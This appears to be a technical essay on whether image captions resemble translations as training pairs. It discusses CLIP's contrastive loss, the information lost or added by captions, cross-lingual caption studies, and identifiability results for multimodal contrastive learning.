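# Image captions and translations as training pairs for shared representations

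## Paired data, shared features and the comparison between images and languages

Paired data are items that belong together, such as a photograph and its caption or an English sentence and its German translation. Engineers train neural networks on such pairs so that the networks can relate pictures to words, or one language to another. Researchers have found components inside multilingual models that become active for the same meaning in several languages. Expecting images and text to come to share components in the same way means assuming that a photograph and its caption are two versions of one message.

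One photograph in the *Multi30K* dataset (Elliott, Frank and colleagues, 2016) shows men building a wall. One English caption reads "Brick layers constructing a wall." Another reads "The two men on the scaffolding are helping to build a red brick wall." A professional translator, who did not see the photograph, translated the shorter caption as "Maurer bauen eine Wand." Both English captions are true, but only the longer one gives the number of men, the scaffolding and the colour of the brick, and only the shorter one gives the men's trade. The German sentence mentions bricklayers, building and a wall, as its English source does.

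Image and text are two modalities, or kinds of data. A caption pair is an image and a text that describes some of what it shows. A translation pair is two texts in different languages that are meant to say the same thing, and a parallel corpus is a collection of translation pairs. Multi30K has 31,014 German translations of English captions and 155,070 German captions that crowdworkers wrote from the photographs alone. Elliott and colleagues could count on a strong correspondence between an English caption and its translation, but they knew only that the independent German captions were supposed to describe the same image as the English ones.

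### Embeddings, features and three possible outcomes

An embedding is the vector that a model computes to represent an image or a text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an image–text model with one network (an encoder) for images and another for text. Both encoders produce vectors of the same length, so a photograph and a sentence become points in one space.

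A feature is a direction in that space that corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as scaffolding. The further an embedding extends along the direction, the more active the feature. No label marks these directions, and they need not line up with the individual coordinates of the vector. Researchers therefore look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) describe in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, an embedding $a$ becomes a code $z$, and the code becomes an approximation of the embedding again:

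$$z = \Pi(aW + b), \qquad a \approx zD.$$

$W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $D$ is the dictionary, with one direction in each row. $\Pi$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero, for instance by keeping only the $k$ largest. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ until the squared difference between $a$ and $zD$ is small. A researcher can collect the images and sentences that activate a given entry most strongly and see what they have in common. When Papadimitriou and colleagues retrained with different random starting values, they got almost the same heavily used directions, but the rarely used ones changed more.

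A model trained on images and text can represent a concept like scaffolding in different ways. It may learn one shared feature, a single direction that is active both for photographs of scaffolding and for sentences that mention it. It may instead learn two partly aligned features, an image direction and a text direction that are active on matching inputs and are similar but not identical. A feature may also be private to one modality, with no counterpart in the other, as one might expect for the grain of a photograph or the tense of a verb. If an experimenter removes a shared scaffolding direction, the model's handling of both photographs and sentences changes. If the features are only partly aligned, removing the text direction removes only the part of the image feature that points the same way.

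Papadimitriou and colleagues define two measures that help to tell these outcomes apart. The modality score of feature $i$ is the share of its average activity that comes from images:

$$\text{modality score}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}.$$

A score near 1 means that almost only images activate the feature, and a score near 0 means that almost only text does. The score cannot separate partly aligned features from private ones, because the image half of a partly aligned pair also scores near 1. Nor does a score of one half prove that a feature is shared, since the direction might be active for dogs in images and for something unrelated in text. The bridge score covers some of this gap. For features $i$ and $j$, with directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, it multiplies how strongly they are active together on matching pairs by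 how similar their directions are:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{matching pairs}}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\cdot\cos(d_i, d_j).$$

The formula implies that a shared feature should have a large score with itself, partly aligned features should have large scores with each other, and a private feature should not have a large score with any feature.

### The contrastive loss

CLIP learns by matching. Training takes a batch of $N$ caption pairs, and the model has to pick out the $N$ true pairings from the $N \times N$ possible ones. Let $u_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $v_i$ the embedding of its caption, both scaled to length one. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can, is

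$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}\;-\;\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right].$$

The product $u_i\cdot v_j$ is the cosine of the angle between an image vector and a text vector, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The left-hand fraction compares image $i$ with every caption in the batch and gives the probability that the model assigns to the correct one. The right-hand fraction compares the caption with every image, which makes the loss symmetric.

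The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity count, and it is learned along with the model's other parameters. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07. At that value, a caption whose cosine with the image is 0.1 higher than another's gets about four times the weight. At 0.01, the lowest value they allowed, it gets about 22,000 times the weight. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with its true caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

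The numerator rewards alignment: the loss falls when an image and its own caption have similar vectors. On its own this would have a useless solution, in which every image and every caption gets the same vector. The denominator rules that out, because the loss rises when an image also lies close to captions of other images. Wang and Isola (2020) gave this second pressure the name uniformity in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. They studied a single encoder $f$ and pairs $(x, y)$ of the same kind of data, such as two crops of one photograph, and proved that as the number $M$ of wrong candidates grows, the loss minus $\log M$ approaches

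$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[f(x)\cdot f(y)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^-)\cdot f(x)/\tau}\Big],$$

where $x^-$ is an unrelated item. The left-hand term is smallest exactly when both members of every pair get the same vector. The right-hand term is smallest when the vectors spread evenly over the sphere of all possible directions, if an encoder that achieves this exists.

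Images and captions are a slightly different case. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, approximate the two-encoder loss by an alignment term and a separate spreading term for each modality. But the denominator in CLIP's actual loss compares images only with captions, so it pushes a photograph away from the captions of other photographs but not directly away from the photographs themselves. In such models, image vectors and text vectors do occupy separate regions, which is known as the modality gap.

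The loss does not measure how much of the photograph a caption covers. "Brick layers constructing a wall" is good enough if it fits its own photograph better than it fits the others in the batch. Measuring coverage requires some information theory.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable $X$ is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

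A fair choice among eight photographs has an entropy of three bits, because three yes-or-no questions settle it. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, once somebody knows $Y$, and mutual information is the amount by which knowing $Y$ reduced it:

$$H(X\mid Y) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2 p(x\mid y), \qquad I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X).$$

Mutual information is the same in both directions. The two conditional entropies can differ, and for caption pairs they matter a great deal.

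Suppose eight equally likely photographs differ in three yes-or-no properties: whether there is scaffolding, whether the brick is red, and whether exactly two men are at work. A captioner picks one property at random and reports it truthfully. The photograph has three bits of entropy and the caption reveals one property, so the mutual information is one bit and two bits of uncertainty about the photograph remain. Someone who sees the photograph still cannot tell which of three true captions the captioner wrote, an uncertainty of $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. Now suppose a translator renders each of the six possible captions into German by a fixed rule. The English caption and the German sentence each have $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits, of entropy, and each determines the other, so the mutual information is all 2.6 bits. Real translation pairs only come close to this, because translators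 choose among wordings and sometimes make mistakes (one Multi30K translator rendered a skater's "gliding" with a German verb for floating).

Daunhawer and colleagues note that the contrastive loss can be interpreted as a lower bound on the mutual information between the two embeddings. The bound is usually $\log N$ minus the loss, where $N$ is the number of pairs in a batch. Since the loss cannot fall below zero, the bound for a batch of 32,768 pairs is at most 15 bits, the information needed to pick one caption out of 32,768. Wang and Isola warn against relying on this interpretation, because training on a tighter bound has often led to worse representations.

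### Images as one more language

The argument from multilingual models is based on efficiency. A model trained on several languages encounters the same facts about houses under the words *house*, *casa* and *Haus*. If it kept a separate internal code for each language, it would have to learn and store every fact several times, each time from only one language's share of the data. A single code for the concept of a dwelling, with some language-specific processing to convert words to and from it, predicts text just as well and uses less capacity. A model with limited capacity should therefore move towards the single code as training goes on. Because the saving comes from shared meaning rather than from alphabets or grammar, a photograph of a house should be able to use the same code. On this view, a caption pair is a kind of translation pair, because the image is another surface form of the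 same concept.

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, build on the theory that limited capacity forces models to find shared representations. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) similarly argues that learning a concept such as grammatical number once takes fewer parameters than learning it again for every language. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) extend the idea of shared representations beyond language. They propose that a model maps inputs with similar meanings to nearby points in one shared space, whatever form the inputs take. Their examples include an image and its caption, and sentences in different languages.

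The multilingual half of the argument has direct support. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports features common to English, French and Chinese, and *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) finds shared structure even in models without a dominant language. But the efficiency of sharing features does not guarantee that a model will share them. Howe and Wingate (2026) show in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* that models can keep redundant copies of the same content even when they train on paired "translations" of it.

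Researchers treated description as translation before any of these models existed. In *Object Recognition as Machine Translation*, Duygulu, Barnard and colleagues (2002) compared image regions to French and words to English. They took 4,500 photographs with four or five keywords each, cut every photograph into regions, and sorted the regions into 500 types by colour, texture and shape. A photograph might come with *sun*, *sea* and *sky*, but nothing marked which region was the sky. Building a translation lexicon posed the same problem, because a bilingual text shows which sentences match but not which words do. Duygulu and colleagues borrowed the standard solution from translation. Their program began with rough guesses at the probability of each word given each region type and used them to estimate which region went with which word in every photograph. It then recomputed the probabilities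 from those estimates and repeated the two steps. The resulting lexicon could predict 80 of the 371 words in the vocabulary. They called annotated images "aligned bitexts", the term for a text in two languages with roughly matching passages, though they noted that the keywords described specific content in the images "but not all of it". Barnard, Duygulu and colleagues (2003) later tested an adapted statistical translation model alongside several other ways of linking regions to words.

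Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) applied the idea to whole sentences in *Show and Tell*. Neural translation systems of the time had an encoder that compressed the source sentence into a vector and a decoder that wrote the translation word by word. They were trained to maximise $p(T\mid S)$, the probability of the translation $T$ given the source $S$. Vinyals and colleagues replaced the sentence encoder with an image network and maximised $p(S\mid I)$, the probability of a sentence given an image. They also adopted BLEU, a score from translation research that counts the words and phrases a system's output shares with human reference texts. BLEU suits captions less well because, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged, an image may have valid descriptions that are missing from the references.

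Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) take the analogy most literally in *Image as a Foreign Language*, which introduced the model BEiT-3. They called images "Imglish" and used 21 million caption pairs as "parallel sentences". The model learned from all its data in the same way, by restoring hidden words or image patches. Images and text share its attention layers, which relate the parts of an input to one another and have 317 million parameters, but each modality also has its own feed-forward layers, with 692 million parameters per modality. Wang and colleagues included the separate layers to capture information specific to each modality. A model would hardly need separate layers on that scale for an ordinary foreign language.

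The whole comparison rests on the premise that paired items carry the same content. Taken strictly, this means that both conditional entropies are close to zero, so that each item nearly determines the other. Good translations come near to that and captions do not. Research on contrastive learning usually relies on a looser premise that *Factorized Contrastive Learning* (2023) calls multi-view redundancy: what the two items share is almost exactly what later tasks will need. For an image $X$, a caption $Y$ and a task $T$, such as naming the main object, this requires

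$$I(X;T\mid Y) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad I(Y;T\mid X) \le \varepsilon,$$

with $\varepsilon$ small. In words, somebody who already has the caption would learn almost nothing more about the task from the image, and the other way round. *What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?* (2024) states as a lemma that under this assumption contrastive training across modalities learns only the shared part, which is harmless for as long as the assumption holds.

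Whether the comparison between images and languages holds depends on the task. The caption "Brick layers constructing a wall" is enough for someone searching for photographs of people at work. A safety inspector who wants to know whether the men are standing on scaffolding needs the photograph, because neither the caption nor a faithful German translation of it includes that detail.

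## What a caption keeps of an image and what a translation keeps of a sentence

The caption "Brick layers constructing a wall" leaves out the scaffolding in the photograph but contains nothing false. A caption that put three men on the scaffolding would cover more of the photograph but be wrong. Pairs therefore differ in more than the amount of missing information, and it helps to distinguish four properties.

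Information lost is what someone could learn from the original but not from its partner. For an image $X$ and a caption $Y$, it is the conditional entropy $H(X\mid Y)$. Choice of what to mention is the captioner's freedom to pick some properties over others. A caption can lose information even when the captioner has no such choice. A captioner who always filled in the same form, giving only the number of people, the weather and the time of day, would lose nearly everything in a photograph, yet anyone who saw the photograph could predict the caption. The number of valid partners is the number of texts that would work equally well, including those that give the same content in other words. Outright error is content in the partner that is false of the original.

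Choice of content and choice of wording both add to what an image cannot predict about its caption. Let $C$ be the set of facts that a caption states. If the text makes clear which facts those are, then

$$H(Y\mid X) = H(C\mid X) + H(Y\mid C, X).$$

$H(C\mid X)$ measures the uncertainty about what to mention, and $H(Y\mid C,X)$ measures the uncertainty about how to word it. In a translation, the source sentence should fix $C$, so only the uncertainty about wording remains.

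In *What Makes for Good Image Captions?*, Chen, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) describe captions as compressed representations that encode only some of an image's "semantic units". They consider a caption good if it contains enough information, repeats little and is easy to read. A captioner is therefore expected to leave things out, whereas a translator who omitted as much would have done a bad job.

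### A scene with ten attributes

Suppose a scene has ten independent yes-or-no attributes, each as likely to be present as absent. A captioner picks three at random and reports them truthfully in a fixed wording. The scene has 10 bits of entropy. The caption gives 3 of them and leaves 7 unknown, so $2^7 = 128$ scenes fit any one caption. There are $\binom{10}{3} = 120$ ways to pick the three attributes, so the captioner's choice adds $\log_2 120$, or about 6.9 bits, that cannot be predicted from the image. This is more than twice the information the caption conveys about the scene.

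A second captioner, working independently, picks three attributes with no overlap in

$$\binom{7}{3}\Big/\binom{10}{3} = \frac{35}{120} \approx 29\%$$

of cases. On average the two captions have 0.9 attributes in common. Each common attribute is worth one bit, so one caption carries only 0.9 bits about the other.

A translator putting one of these captions into German can choose among four equally good wordings, which makes 2 bits of free choice. The German sentence determines all 9.9 bits of the caption's entropy (6.9 for which attributes the caption mentions and 3 for their values). Two translators choose the same wording only a quarter of the time, but their sentences always have the same content.

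| | Caption of the scene | Translation of the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Bits in the original | 10 | 9.9 |
| Bits of the original that the text carries | 3 | 9.9 |
| Bits lost | 7 | 0 |
| Bits of choice that the original does not settle | 6.9 | 2 |
| Bits that two independent versions have in common | 0.9 | 9.9 |

Errors would further reduce the information the captions convey. If the captioner gets one value in twenty wrong, each reported attribute conveys about 0.71 bits instead of 1, and the whole caption about 2.1 instead of 3. Readers can see which attributes a caption leaves out but not which of its statements are wrong.

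### Captions of the same photographs

In the example, captioners choose at random, but Multi30K gives some idea of what real captioners do. Elliott and colleagues selected one English caption per photograph for translation, with equal numbers of short, medium and long captions. The independent German descriptions came from 185 crowdworkers, who followed a translated version of the instructions for the English captions. One worker described the builders as two bricklayers building a house together. The longer English caption has a wall instead of a house, and the German one mentions neither scaffolding nor red brick. For the photograph of the skater on her phone, an English-speaking worker mentioned that she was young and a German one gave the colour of her shirt.

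The German translations are also longer than the independent German descriptions, averaging 11.1 words against 9.6. A likely reason is that translators have to find German for everything in the English sentence, while crowdworkers can stop as soon as they have described the picture. The choice of source captions does not explain the difference, since the English captions given to the translators were slightly shorter than English captions in general (11.9 words against 12.3).

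*Findings of the Second Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation* (2017) describes a later extension of the dataset that added French translations. In *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017) gathered Dutch descriptions for 2,014 of the same photographs. On a subset with 5,070 descriptions per language, they counted the descriptions that used a negation to mention something absent from the picture, as in "two boys without T-shirts". They found 11 in Dutch, 20 in German and 27 in English, which are similar rates for something so rare. But people writing in different languages used a negation for the same photograph in only four cases. Captions in two languages can therefore have similar overall statistics even when they describe individual pictures differently.

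#### How much two languages have in common

The most direct measurement of how captions differ across languages comes from Ye, Santy and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic and Expressive Variations in Image Captions Across Languages*. Much of their data is from Crossmodal-3600, a collection of 3,600 photographs that fluent speakers captioned in 36 languages, of which they used English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. GPT-4 translated every caption into English, and another language model extracted the objects, their relations and their attributes. After merging different words for the same thing, the researchers compared sets of three captions in one language with sets of three captions in three different languages. The single-language sets contained 2.98 different objects on average and the mixed sets 4.35, or 46.0% more. The mixed sets also had 66.1% more relations and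 66.8% more attributes. Captions written by AI models also varied across languages, but less, with 21.9% more objects in the mixed sets.

Captions in any two of the languages shared only 63.1% of their objects and 39.5% of their relations. Ye and colleagues asked native speakers to check GPT-4's translations, to make sure they were not causing the differences. The speakers judged that 98.42% of the important visual information had survived translation. The figures are not on one scale, because people judged the translations and software compared the captions, which different people had written independently. But the difference in method is unlikely to account for a gap that wide.

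It is less certain that the variation comes from language. Berger and Ponti (2024), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, point out that Crossmodal-3600 had only two annotators per language, so a difference between German and Japanese captions may be a difference between a few individuals. This hardly matters for the comparison with translation, because in either case the photograph does not determine which of its contents the caption mentions.

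Berger and Ponti covered 31 languages. They recorded which of 25 kinds of thing each photograph shows and measured how often captions mention a kind that is visible. The figure was 69% for animals, 67% for food and 66% for people, but only 11% for bags and 7% for jewellery, so captioners are far from choosing at random. Captions nearly always leave out jewellery, so its omission is predictable and involves little choice. It is harder to predict whether a caption will mention a visible person, because about a third do not. Languages differed most in how often captions mention sky, followed by plants and mountains, all of which tend to be in the background.

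Berger and Ponti got round the small number of annotators by comparing the English captions of MSCOCO, a collection of about 120,000 photographs, with captions that some 2,100 people had written in Japanese for the same photographs. Japanese captioners mentioned clothing 2.09 times as often as English-speaking captioners, who mentioned buildings 1.42 times as often as the Japanese captioners. The task may explain part of this, because MSCOCO's organisers asked captioners to skip unimportant details and the Japanese project's rules did not include that request. But the ratio for clothing was even higher, at 3.78, in Crossmodal-3600, where all captioners had the same guidelines.

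#### Guesses and mistakes

Captioners also write things that the photograph does not show. Van Miltenburg and colleagues discuss a picture of a man by a pond in the Tuileries Garden in Paris. A Dutch worker named the garden correctly, while an American worker wrongly placed the scene at the Washington Monument. Other workers, who did not recognise the place, described the man's white hoodie instead. Van Miltenburg and colleagues conclude that what people mention is a poor guide to what is relevant in a picture, because people fall back on whatever they happen to know.

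Workers in all three languages inferred that an older woman in another photograph was a grandmother. They may have been right, but nobody could tell from the picture. Crossmodal-3600's guidelines expressly allow such assumptions as long as nothing in the image contradicts them. A caption can therefore contain information about the world that its image lacks, just as an image can contain information that its caption leaves out.

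### Where translations are not one-to-one

Real translators have far more than four wordings to choose from. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) collected ten human translations for each of 500 English sentences, into French and into German. On BLEU, where identical texts score 100, two French translations of the same sentence scored 44.5 on average when compared with each other, and two German translations scored 32.1. A small choice can change the score a lot. One valid French translation of a question about an election used the masculine *choix* where the reference had the feminine *élection*, so the words that agree with the noun changed too.

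Ott and colleagues also found that a stock sentence from the records of the European Parliament, "(The President cut off the speaker)", appears almost 800 times in their training data, with 36 different French translations. The choice of translation for this short sentence therefore carries at most 5.2 bits ($\log_2 36$).

For ordinary sentences the figure is much higher. In *Humans Outperform Machines at the Bilingual Shannon Game*, Ghazvininejad and Knight (2016) had people guess an English translation one character at a time while looking at the Spanish original. The number of guesses shows how predictable each character is. From these counts, Ghazvininejad and Knight estimated that about 0.42 bits per character remain uncertain, compared with 1.25 when people guess without the Spanish. At that rate, a translator's choices account for about 42 bits in a 100-character sentence. The experiment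 had only a handful of players and a few thousand guesses, and the bounds on the estimate are 0.21 and 0.48. Ghazvininejad and Knight also calculated that about 0.29 bits per character of the Spanish wording cannot be recovered from the English.

Translation systems give a similar picture. Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020), in *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it*, measured how much a source sentence helps a model to predict its translation:

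$$\mathrm{XMI}(S\to T) = H_{q_{\mathrm{LM}}}(T) - H_{q_{\mathrm{MT}}}(T\mid S).$$

$H_{q_{\mathrm{LM}}}(T)$ is the number of bits a language model needs to encode the translation $T$ alone, and $H_{q_{\mathrm{MT}}}(T\mid S)$ is the number a translation model needs given the source $S$. In European Parliament speeches, an English sentence took 154.2 bits alone and 57.3 bits given the source, averaged over 20 source languages. The source accounted for the difference of 96.9 bits, or 63%. The remaining 57.3 bits reflect both the translator's freedom to choose a wording and the model's imperfect predictions.

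These numbers may make translation look looser than it is, because they include every unpredictable character, even where the content is unaffected. A translator who writes "begin" where a colleague would write "start" adds bits without changing the content. The native speakers' judgement that over 98% of the visual information survives suggests that most of the uncertainty comes from harmless differences like this, though this is an inference from a different sort of text. Consistent with this, *Grounded and Well-rounded* (2023) found that models that had learned from a second language were in several instances closer to models trained on a paraphrase-like task.

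The same subtraction works for captions, with an image in place of the source sentence. *A Grounded Typology of Word Classes* (Haley, Goldwater and Ponti, 2024) measured how much less surprising each word of a caption becomes when a model is given the image. Across 30 languages, the image helped most with nouns, then adjectives, then verbs, and there was no consistent evidence that it helped with conjunctions. It helps more with "zebra" than with "woman", because "zebra" is harder to guess without it. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) applies these measurements to 213,677 captions and finds that the image makes surprisal more even across each caption, as one would expect if it mainly helps with the words hardest to guess.

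Haley and colleagues treat the image as a stand-in for meaning and interpret the surprise that remains as the uncertainty left once the meaning is known. This interpretation doesn't fully fit independent captions, because the remaining surprise also includes the captioner's choice of what to mention. Haley and colleagues knew that independent captions describe different aspects of an image, so they repeated the analysis on two collections of translated captions, one of them Multi30K. Neither they nor Bugliarello and colleagues put images and source sentences on a common scale.

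Some of a translator's choices do change the content. Persian has separate words for a maternal and a paternal uncle, so anyone translating "uncle" into Persian must specify which one, and anyone translating back into English drops that detail. Ott and colleagues list gender, tense and number among the details that a target language may require when the source sentence lacks them. If the context doesn't supply the missing detail, the translator has to guess and may be wrong. A captioner is much freer in choosing which details to include than a translator who must add the ones that grammar requires.

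Large parallel corpora also contain pairs that are not proper translations, because their builders supplement professional work with text from the web. Some of the mined sentences translate only part of the source, and others add material that the source lacks. Ott and colleagues found that in 1.1% to 2.0% of the pairs in two standard training sets, the "translation" was largely a copy of the source. When they replaced 1% of the translations in a clean corpus with copies, a system trained on it lost 3.3 BLEU points if it searched through 20 candidate translations at a time.

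### Transcripts, detailed captions and alt-text

Captions and translations therefore differ by degree on each of the four properties, and the properties need not vary together. A transcript of a recording, for example, resembles a caption in how much it loses, since it omits the speaker's voice, accent and mood and every noise in the room. But the transcriber has almost no choice about what to write down, less than a translator has, and two careful transcripts of a clear recording will differ in little more than punctuation and hesitations.

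A detailed caption is closer to a translation than a short one is, because it loses less of the image. *Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026) ranks captions by their total surprisal under the language model GPT-2, and the total rises steadily from one-phrase captions to dense descriptions. However, longer texts have higher totals by construction, and unusual wording raises the total as much as extra content does. How much a caption keeps also depends on how annotators divide the work. *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)* (2025) proposes a method in which one annotator describes an image and later annotators add to the description. The alternative is to merge descriptions written separately. In the ten-attribute scene, four captioners who avoid repeating each other can cover all ten attributes, while four who work separately cover 7.6 on average.

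A more detailed caption is more likely to contain an error, because each added statement could be wrong. If one reported value in twenty is wrong, a caption that reports three attributes contains at least one mistake in 14% of cases, and a caption that reports all ten does in 40%. A long caption can also be worded and ordered in more ways, so even if it loses little of the scene, it may be one of a great many valid captions for the image.

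Web alt-text, the description that a page's author attaches to an image for people who cannot see it, probably departs further from the image than an ordinary caption does in most respects. Its author has no annotation guidelines, often knows things that nobody could see in the picture, such as a person's name or a product's model number, and may write about the page instead of the image. Ye and colleagues describe how dataset builders try to remove the worst pairs by using models such as CLIP to discard texts that do not seem descriptive enough of their images, a filter that also favours English. This filter can catch text unrelated to its image but is less suited to catching omissions.

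## What contrastive training can recover when one side of a pair is incomplete

An image encoder could represent the scaffolding in a photo of bricklayers even when the caption leaves it out. Whether contrastive training rewards this depends on what the training captions mention. Several groups have proved what the best possible encoders must represent.

### Identifiability

Suppose a few hidden causes, such as an object's shape, its colour and the position of a lamp, determine every pixel of an image through an unknown function. A training method identifies these causes if its best solutions provably recover them from the data alone. This is usually impossible with single images. Daunhawer and colleagues cite a 1999 result showing that independent samples are not enough to recover the causes when the function is nonlinear. A second view of the same causes can resolve the ambiguity if the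 two views share a signal and otherwise differ enough. A caption can serve as the second view of a photograph, and a translation as the second view of a sentence.

Even with two views, the proofs discussed here recover a group of causes and not each cause separately. Let $c$ be such a group, for instance shape and colour together. A representation $\hat c$ block-identifies $c$ if

$$\hat c = h(c)$$

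for some invertible function $h$. The representation then contains all the information in the group and nothing else, but $h$ may mix the causes in any way. An embedding that block-identifies shape and colour need not have one direction for shape and another for colour. Block-identifiability therefore concerns what an embedding contains. It does not guarantee the separate features that researchers look for with sparse autoencoders.

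### Shared content and unreliable style

Daunhawer and colleagues divide the causes of a pair into four groups. Content, $c$, has the same value on both sides. Style, $s$, influences both sides, but the text receives an altered copy $\tilde s$, in which every style variable has some chance of changing. The other two groups, $m_x$ and $m_t$, affect only the image or only the text. An image $x$ and its text $t$ arise as

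$$x = r_x(c, s, m_x), \qquad t = r_t(c, \tilde s, m_t),$$

where $r_x$ and $r_t$ are smooth, invertible functions and all causes vary continuously. In place of the real contrastive loss, the proof uses an idealised one for an image encoder $f_x$ and a text encoder $f_t$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_x(x) - f_t(t)\rVert - \tfrac12\big[H(f_x(x)) + H(f_t(t))\big].$$

The first term is the average distance between the two embeddings of a pair. $H$ is the continuous version of entropy and rewards each encoder for spreading out its embeddings, as the denominator does in the real loss. Because every coordinate of an embedding lies between 0 and 1, $H$ is zero if the embeddings are spread perfectly evenly and negative otherwise. It falls to minus infinity if they collapse onto a point or, in two dimensions, onto a line.

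Daunhawer and colleagues prove that smooth encoders that minimise the contrastive loss block-identify the content if the embedding has exactly as many coordinates as there are content variables. The embedding then does not depend on style or modality-specific factors.

They tested this on artificial data with five variables of each kind, where each style variable had a 75% chance of changing between the two sides. They trained the encoders with an ordinary contrastive loss, then tried to predict each variable from the embeddings. The scores below are $R^2$ values, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none.

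| Relations between the variables | Content | Style | Modality-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Correlated within each group | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Style depends on content | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

The style scores could be high even if the encoders did not use style, because style that depends on content can be partly predicted from it. To test this, Daunhawer and colleagues shuffled the content between test examples, which broke the link between content and style. The style score fell to 0.03 where style depended on content but the variables within each group were independent. It stayed at 0.50 where variables were correlated within groups and style did not depend on content. Correlated content variables take up less room in the embedding, which left space for some style.

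A second experiment used rendered scenes with generated descriptions. The shape and position of an object always matched between image and text. Its colour matched only loosely, because the text took the nearest colour name from one of three palettes chosen at random. Embeddings with at least three or four coordinates encoded shape and position well, and larger ones also encoded colour. They mostly did not encode the object's rotation, the spotlight's position or the background colour, which the text never described. Contrary to the theorem, which of five sentence patterns a description followed could also be predicted from the text embeddings, with 48% to 80% accuracy compared with 20% for guessing. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing coming in a few distinct types, while the theorem assumes continuous causes. They conclude that contrastive training without a limit on capacity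 can encode any shared factor, including one that matches only loosely.

*Aligned, yet distinct* (Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to any number of modalities, using a different loss, and stores whatever the modalities do not share in separate private representations. In the paper's example, an image shows a sphere with a cyan chessboard pattern, and the text mentions only the colour and the pattern. The image's private representation therefore holds the shape, while the text's is empty.

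This roughly describes the scaffolding in the bricklayers' photograph. However, Daunhawer and colleagues' model requires image-only factors to be independent of the content. That assumption fits camera noise but not scaffolding, which is much more common in pictures of people building walls than in pictures of people on the phone.

### Properties that captions omit or misstate

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, drop that restriction. In their model, an image has semantic properties, which are those people can describe, and these may depend on one another in any way. Only factors such as camera noise and writing style must be independent of them. A caption has selection bias when it omits some of the semantic properties, and perturbation bias when it misstates some of those it includes. In one of their examples,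 the image shows a large black cat and the caption describes a red cat, so the caption omits the size, misstates the colour and gets only the shape right. In the model, every caption omits the same properties. The properties that can be misstated are also the same for every caption, but they need not be misstated every time.

Cai and colleagues use the same idealised loss and give the embedding one coordinate for each property that the text never omits or gets wrong. They prove that the best encoders depend only on those properties, including the image encoder, even though the image shows everything.

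The proof starts with two encoders that achieve a loss of zero. Both use only the reliably stated properties and rescale them so that the embeddings spread evenly. Each training pair then gets two identical vectors, and both entropies are zero. Neither the distance nor a negated entropy can be less than zero, so any other optimal encoders must also give each training pair identical vectors and spread the embeddings evenly.

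If the image encoder used size, photographs of a large cat and a small cat would get different vectors. Both photographs can come with the caption "a black cat", and the text encoder has to give this caption one vector, which cannot equal both image vectors, so the average distance would be above zero. The image encoder must ignore camera noise for the same reason. The text encoder must ignore colour, because the cat in a single photograph can be captioned as black or as red. If the encoder used the stated colour, these captions would get different vectors and could not both match the photograph. The embedding can therefore contain only reliably stated properties, and it must contain all of them, because it could not fill its coordinates evenly with fewer.

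A small calculation shows how large these penalties are. Let shape, colour and size each be a number drawn uniformly and independently between 0 and 1. Every caption gives the correct shape and omits the size, and a quarter of captions replace the colour with a random value. The embedding has one coordinate.

| Image coordinate | Text coordinate | Average distance | Idealised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
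| Shape | Stated shape | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | Stated colour | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Size | Stated shape | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Size | Always 1/2 | 1/4 | Infinite |

The penalty for size is 1/3, the average distance between two independent random values. The same penalty applies to colour only a quarter of the time. In the last row, the text encoder outputs middle values regardless of the caption, which reduces the distance but gives every caption the same vector.

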